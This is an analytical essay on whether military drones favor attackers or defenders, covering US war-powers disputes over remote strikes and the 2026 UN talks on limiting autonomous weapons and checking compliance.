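Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020 is the usual evidence that drones favor attackers. The two countries fought for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders that Armenians had controlled since the early 1990s. Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about 60 air defense systems early in the war, and Armenia lost around a third of its tanks.

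Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, attribute this success mainly to Armenia's weak defenses. Most of its antiaircraft missiles dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some could not track small, slow aircraft. Armenia could do little to jam the drones' radio links, and its radars did not share data well. Some of the same types of drone had fared worse against better defenses in Libya and Syria. Late in the war, Armenia began bringing down some drones with newer Russian jammers and missiles, but it had too few of these systems to change the outcome.

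Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. The two countries' military budgets were almost equal in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with drones, jamming equipment and experienced personnel. The drones therefore widened an existing gap, although people expect cheap weapons to help the weaker side.

Infantry fought the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched for five days through forests and up cliffs to reach it. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armor, so the soldiers used rockets and artillery support to fight about 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets. Armenia gave up the war after losing the city.

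In Ukraine, small drones have mostly helped defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay hidden. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former lawmaker, told UA.News that Russian assault groups have shrunk from dozens of soldiers to a few. James Patton Rogers and James Wesley Hutto, in *The drone revolution?*, argue that the stalemate led both armies to use so many drones, rather than the reverse. The timing supports them, since Ukraine turned to mass drone production in late 2023, when its counteroffensive had failed and it was short of artillery shells. Drones can still prolong the stalemate, however.

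The wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine suggest that which side drones favor depends on the drone's job and the defenses it meets. Larger drones help an attacker who can destroy or jam the enemy's air defenses. Short-range drones put forces that have to move at a disadvantage, including ground robots attacking a trench.

### Weak governments and armed groups

Rogers and Hutto find stronger effects in wars where one side has few modern weapons or limited aims. Their main example is the Houthi movement in Yemen, which had no air force when Saudi Arabia intervened against it in 2015. By 2022 it had carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 rocket or missile attacks, many of them deep inside Saudi Arabia. Drones made up 15 percent of the strikes in 2015 and nearly 90 percent in 2022.

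Saudi Arabia agreed to a truce in 2022 and in 2023 restored relations with Iran, the Houthis' sponsor. Saudi officials reportedly wanted Iran to promise to stop the attacks. Missiles did some of the damage, the ground war had stalled, and Saudi Arabia could end its campaign without risking its survival, so Rogers and Hutto go too far in calling the drones a "magic bullet". Still, the case shows that a poor armed group can do more damage than a rich state will accept to continue an intervention.

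The Houthis later used drones and missiles against merchant ships in the Red Sea. American warships often shot down the drones with missiles that cost more than $1 million each. An attacker can gain from such an exchange even if none of the drones hits its target.

In Ethiopia, drones helped a government that was losing. In late 2021, rebels from the Tigray region came within about 85 miles (137 kilometers) of the capital. The government bought drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Iran and used them to patrol the only paved road that supplied the rebels, who had no drones. Drone strikes and ground attacks drove the rebels back about 270 miles (435 kilometers). Rogers and Hutto conclude that drones saved the government, though they acknowledge that reliable information about individual strikes is scarce.

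Both the Houthis and the Ethiopian government depended on foreign suppliers. Chávez and Swed (2024), in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, find a similar pattern in data on 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. Ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of whether a group adopted drones. Iranian sponsorship also mattered, and groups that attacked more often or traded drugs were more likely to adopt them.

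Low prices do not help all weak groups equally, because a group also needs someone to supply parts and training. The study measures who adopted drones but not who won. Its data end before FPV drones became common, and groups may need such contacts less now as people have learned from videos of the war in Ukraine.

### Which of the skeptics' points have held

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, predicted that the drones of the time would have little effect on wars between states because they were slow, vulnerable to air defenses and unable to take or hold territory. They expected drones to matter more in counterterrorism, in domestic repression and in the hands of armed groups.

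The point about vulnerability has held for large drones. Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2s hit Russian targets early in the war but became much less useful once Russia had organized its air defenses and jamming. The expectations about internal conflict and armed groups have also held up well, as Ethiopia and the Houthis show.

The prediction about wars between states has not held for small drones, which now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Horowitz and colleagues limited their claim to existing drones and named stealth, speed and swarms as advances that could change the picture. None of these explains the rise of the FPV drone, which pilots usually fly singly rather than in swarms. The main change was that drones became cheap and numerous. An army can lose most of its FPV drones and still benefit if the rest hit soldiers or vehicles, so being easy to shoot down matters much less than it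 did for a drone that costs millions.

The evidence on whether drones help countries coerce other governments is mixed. In CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, Fuhrmann said drones were "mostly unhelpful" for this because air defenses could stop them. Houthi drones, however, reached Saudi Arabia's oil industry despite its modern air defenses. But Russia has launched far more long-range drones at Ukraine without forcing it to give in, probably because Ukraine is fighting for its survival.

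Calcara and colleagues argued that drones do not help the weak catch up, because they need expensive supporting equipment and highly skilled people. This is still true of large offensives such as Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, which depended on jamming, satellite links and armored vehicles as well as robots. It is less true of defense with FPV drones, which need no airfield. Russia has cut its training for drone operators from three months to two, according to Portal Obronny.

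Calcara and colleagues also warned that drones alone would not overcome Ukraine's military inferiority. Pettyjohn likewise concluded in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (March 2024) that drones would not decide who wins. Both judgments have held so far, since neither side has won.

Drones can help a weaker country defend itself even if they cannot hold ground. Ukraine does not have to conquer Russia to keep its independence, and drones serve that aim by stopping Russian soldiers from advancing. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Amos Fox, who overlooks this when he calls drones strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they cannot take or hold ground.

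## Law on starting wars and talks on limiting autonomous weapons

International law on starting wars applies whether or not the attacker's own soldiers are in danger. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and a missile counts as force whether a drone or a crewed jet fires it. National laws can differ. In the United States, Congress can partly control how long a president may fight, and two administrations have argued that one of its main limits does not apply when Americans face little danger.

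### The 60-day limit

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to prevent another long, undeclared war like the one in Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, a president must notify Congress within 48 hours of ordering an action that results in hostilities. The president must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress has approved it, but can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely. The law does not define "hostilities".

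President Obama reported the air campaign in Libya to Congress on March 21, 2011, so the 60 days ended on May 20. The campaign continued, and in June the administration told Congress that it did not amount to hostilities. Its report cited the absence of ground troops, of sustained fighting and of "U.S. casualties or a serious threat thereof". In the summary by FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, the administration argued that the mission was limited and that the risks of escalation and of harm to American forces were low.

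The argument rested on Libya's limited ability to hurt the Americans, not on the use of drones. Crewed American aircraft also flew over Libya, and one crashed in March, though both crew members survived. The Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had both advised Obama that the campaign counted as hostilities, but he sided with other lawyers. On June 24 the House of Representatives voted down both a resolution to authorize the campaign and a bill to restrict its funding. The campaign went on until October.

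The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025. On September 2, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Trump notified Congress two days later, so the 60-day deadline fell on November 3. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes* counted at least 13 more attacks and over 60 deaths by the eve of the deadline. T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the strikes did not meet the definition of hostilities, as Lyngaas reported in *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes*.

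The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quotes a senior official who said that even on the broadest reading, the law applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". The official added that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans.

The official's argument goes further than the one about Libya. Obama's lawyers relied on several limits together, including a low risk of escalation, while the official relies almost entirely on the safety of Americans. By that argument, a president could bomb a country for years without asking Congress, as long as the country could not hit back.

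### The case against the argument

Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* treats the argument that the boat strikes were not "hostilities" as a way around the law, and cites the law's drafting history. A House committee explained in 1973 that it had chosen the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired yet, if there was a clear danger of fighting. FCNL points out that the administration called the strikes part of an armed conflict while denying that they were hostilities. If the committee's usage is right, the two statements cannot both be true.

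Defenders of the administration can reply that a committee report is not law, and that the resolution refers to *introducing* armed forces into hostilities, which suggests sending people into danger. But the committee was concerned about the risk of being drawn into a war, and a drone strike can start one even if its operator is safe.

The boat strikes continued after the deadline. In October, the Senate had narrowly rejected a resolution to stop them. In January 2026, American troops raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and on February 28 Trump began a sustained bombing campaign against Iran. Congress had approved neither. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, sees a new norm in which a president can invade a country without congressional approval.

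The administration used a different argument about Iran, whose missiles could reach American bases. Sixty-two days after the bombing began, on May 1, it told Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" because of a ceasefire on April 7. Just Security (2026) rejects this claim, partly because American military operations against Iran had continued.

These cases are good evidence that governments cite their soldiers' safety to get around a legal limit, but weaker evidence that safety makes leaders start wars. The 60-day limit restricts how long a president fights, and both presidents ordered the first strikes long before it mattered. Trump also made a different argument when Americans were exposed. The safety argument is probably most useful in long campaigns against opponents who cannot hit back, where Sterbenz and Trager expected robots to make the biggest difference to a state's willingness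 to fight.

Congress could close the gap by changing the definition of hostilities. The National Security Powers Act, a 2021 Senate bill that did not become law, would have counted any use of lethal force as hostilities, including force that Americans apply remotely.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Most international efforts to restrict robotic forces address autonomous weapons but not remotely operated ones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

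A group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on the night of September 4, 2026. The elements define autonomous weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply to them, require "control and human judgment", and call for measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible. The text is not binding, and the group did not decide whether it would become a treaty.

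The definition took years to settle. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained on the last day that the new version is based on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, but treats an attack differently if soldiers have themselves identified the particular formation to be attacked.

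On this reading, a Hornet that searches an area and picks out military vehicles by itself is probably an autonomous weapon, while an FPV drone whose pilot selects a truck before software takes over for the last few hundred meters probably is not. This distinction would let Ukraine keep the guidance software that helps its drones work despite jamming, which may be one reason it can accept new rules. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

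Some governments thought the final text left out too much. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethics, or whether a weapon's behavior is predictable and explainable.

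Human Rights Watch adds that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This matters for the threshold for using force because humanitarian law governs how armies fight, regardless of who started the war or whether they had a right to. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh had asked for the broader wording because it would also include the law on when states may use force.

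### The review conference and the General Assembly

The next decision was up to a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on new rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but their proposal failed. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

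Early on November 21, the conference agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they can recommend whether it should be binding. This is a small step forward from their earlier task, which was only to formulate elements. But a state that opposes a treaty can block one in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026.

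Russia holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. It has consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* explains. At the preparatory meeting, the United States praised the new definition and asked for several more years of technical work.

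China's position is less clear. It told the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention by consensus, but the definition it proposed in 2018 was so narrow that it covered only weapons that nobody can stop once started, which few armies would want. India opposes stigmatizing the technology and wants more time for discussion.

A majority of states want a treaty. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, and LB.ua reported more than 100 at the November conference. The totals probably differ because some states would accept a treaty but have not formally called for negotiations.

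Support is wider in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists "lowering the threshold for conflict" among the resolution's concerns. A similar resolution won 156 votes in committee in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a ban. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

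Support has therefore stayed about the same while the demands have grown, from collecting governments' views in 2023 to opening negotiations in 2026. The concern about the threshold for war has not led to any proposal in Geneva to address it.

### What human control would change

The proposals differ in which of the three claims about robotic forces they address.

| Proposal | Threshold for using force | Escalation | Balance of power |
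|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of autonomous weapons | No direct effect | Fewer accidents, if the rule is strict | Favors armies with many operators |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Little effect | Fewer deaths from machines' errors | Hurts armies short of infantry |
| Approval by the legislature for attacks with machines | Raises it | Fewer long campaigns | Binds democracies more than dictatorships |
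| Limits on long-range weapons near borders | Makes surprise attacks harder | Less pressure to strike first | Favors defenders |
| Hotlines and rules for incidents | Little effect | Helps contain accidents | Little effect |

Requiring human control does not address the threshold for war, because a remotely operated robot spares the attacker's soldiers just as an autonomous one does. An army could obey a strict rule on human control and still send 28 robots at a trench without risking any infantry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' proposal to keep people on the battlefield would address the threshold, but it is not among the elements the experts adopted.

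The rule is better suited to preventing accidents between machines that react faster than people, though how much it would help depends on what "control" means. If a person had to approve every shot, two swarms could not start a battle by misreading each other. But Israel argued in September that people can also exercise judgment when they design a weapon, set its limits and decide to launch it. It supported changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because the older phrase might imply continuous supervision. Two armies could satisfy Israel's version of the rule and still lose control of their swarms within seconds.

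Singapore gave the best argument for flexibility. Missiles may reach a ship or base within seconds of detection, too fast for a person to intervene usefully, so requiring constant human control would ban defenses that save lives. A rule could exempt weapons that shoot only at incoming missiles and drones. This would carry less risk of escalation than exempting weapons used in attacks, since a mistake would usually destroy an uncrewed machine, although a defensive system can also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

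The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a compromise. It told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Users must therefore be able to limit a weapon's targets, the area where it operates and how long it stays active. These limits would not stop two swarms from clashing, but they would restrict how far the clash could spread. A time limit that made an aircraft turn back after an hour without contact would also help in Haas's scenario, in which an autonomous aircraft attacks after a ceasefire.

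In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and radars. Of the proposals in Geneva, this one would affect attacks on infantry the most. A ground robot could no longer search a trench for soldiers and attack them by itself, though a remote operator could still use it to kill them. The proposal would do little to protect nuclear forces, because a missile launcher is also a military objective by nature.

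Strict rules could shift the balance of power too. An army that must assign a person to every machine needs more trained operators, and Russia has a larger population to recruit them from than Ukraine does. Jamming would also work better against machines that have to stop when they lose contact. An outnumbered country might accept such a rule if it expected Russia to obey it, so checking compliance is especially important.

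### Checking compliance

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person must approve its attacks, and a software update could change that after the inspection. The new definition covers whatever a weapon is capable of, so an inspector would still need to examine the software. Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments would probably refuse to share theirs too.

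In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking records of attacks instead. Each time a person approved an attack, the system would save the video, the time and the operator's identity. It would then calculate a hash of the record, a short code that would come out different if anyone altered the record. The army would hand over only the hashes. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for its record and check it against the hash.

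Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If 1 percent of attacks lacked human approval, checking 300 records at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But an army could leave forbidden attacks out of the records or have an operator approve attacks without reviewing them. This method could help states at peace trust each other, but it would be far less reliable during a war.

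Limits on a weapon's range are easier to check. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors visited bases to confirm that the missiles had been destroyed. The treaty defined a cruise missile broadly enough that Russia later accused American armed drones of violating it. The United States answered that its drones return to base and so are not missiles. That answer would not apply to one-way attack drones such as the Geran, which do not return.

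The treaty ended in 2019, but two neighbors could reduce the fear of a first strike with a similar limit that keeps long-range attack drones away from their border. Satellites can find large launch sites and airfields, but they would have missed the drones carried by truck in Operation Spiderweb. A border zone would therefore offer little protection against an opponent willing to smuggle weapons in.

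### Measures that need less trust

Hotlines require less of both sides because neither has to reveal or give up a weapon. The directors of military operations of India and Pakistan agreed on the May 2025 ceasefire by telephone. A call would come too late to stop a clash between swarms, but it could come before the next wave. However, a call cannot show whether an attack was an accident, because a government that intended it would also claim that it was one. Fearon identified the same problem in all talk between rivals.

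Rules agreed in advance can make such claims more believable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea, under which their ships kept clear of each other and did not simulate attacks. If two countries agreed to keep drones a certain distance from their border, repeated violations would be hard to pass off as accidents. India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to keep combat aircraft at least 10 kilometers from each other's airspace. India counts hundreds of drone intrusions each year, so a similar rule for drones would probably need to cover smugglers' drones too, or at least help each army tell them apart from military ones.

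Existing agreements may also fail to cover robotic forces because they count people and heavy weapons. Under the Vienna Document of 2011, European countries, the United States and Canada give notice of military exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. An army could rehearse an attack with thousands of drones and ground robots without reaching either number. A rule that included uncrewed vehicles would be simple to write, but small drones would still be hard to count.

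The American delegation in Geneva proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure. India made a similar suggestion. Such exchanges might correct some exaggerated fears about a rival's weapons, but a government would have little reason to describe the practices that worry its neighbors most.

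Nuclear weapons have received more specific attention. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that people keep control over nuclear command systems (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution. All but Russia had pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes probably do not mean they reject the principle. The resolution covers the command of nuclear weapons, not conventional drone attacks on a launcher or a submarine in port. An agreement to keep drones away from nuclear bases would address such attacks more directly, and a state could detect violations at its own bases.

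Only the measures in national law directly address the threshold for using force. Schleusener proposes that authority for semi-autonomous weapons expire unless Congress renews it, which would force regular votes. The boat strikes suggest that a reporting requirement alone is too weak, since Trump notified Congress on time and then denied that the deadline applied. A stronger law would count remote attacks as hostilities and cut off funding automatically at the deadline. The president would then need a majority in Congress to continue the attacks, instead of opponents needing one to stop them. Such a law would not constrain governments without an independent legislature, which include several of the heaviest users of drones.
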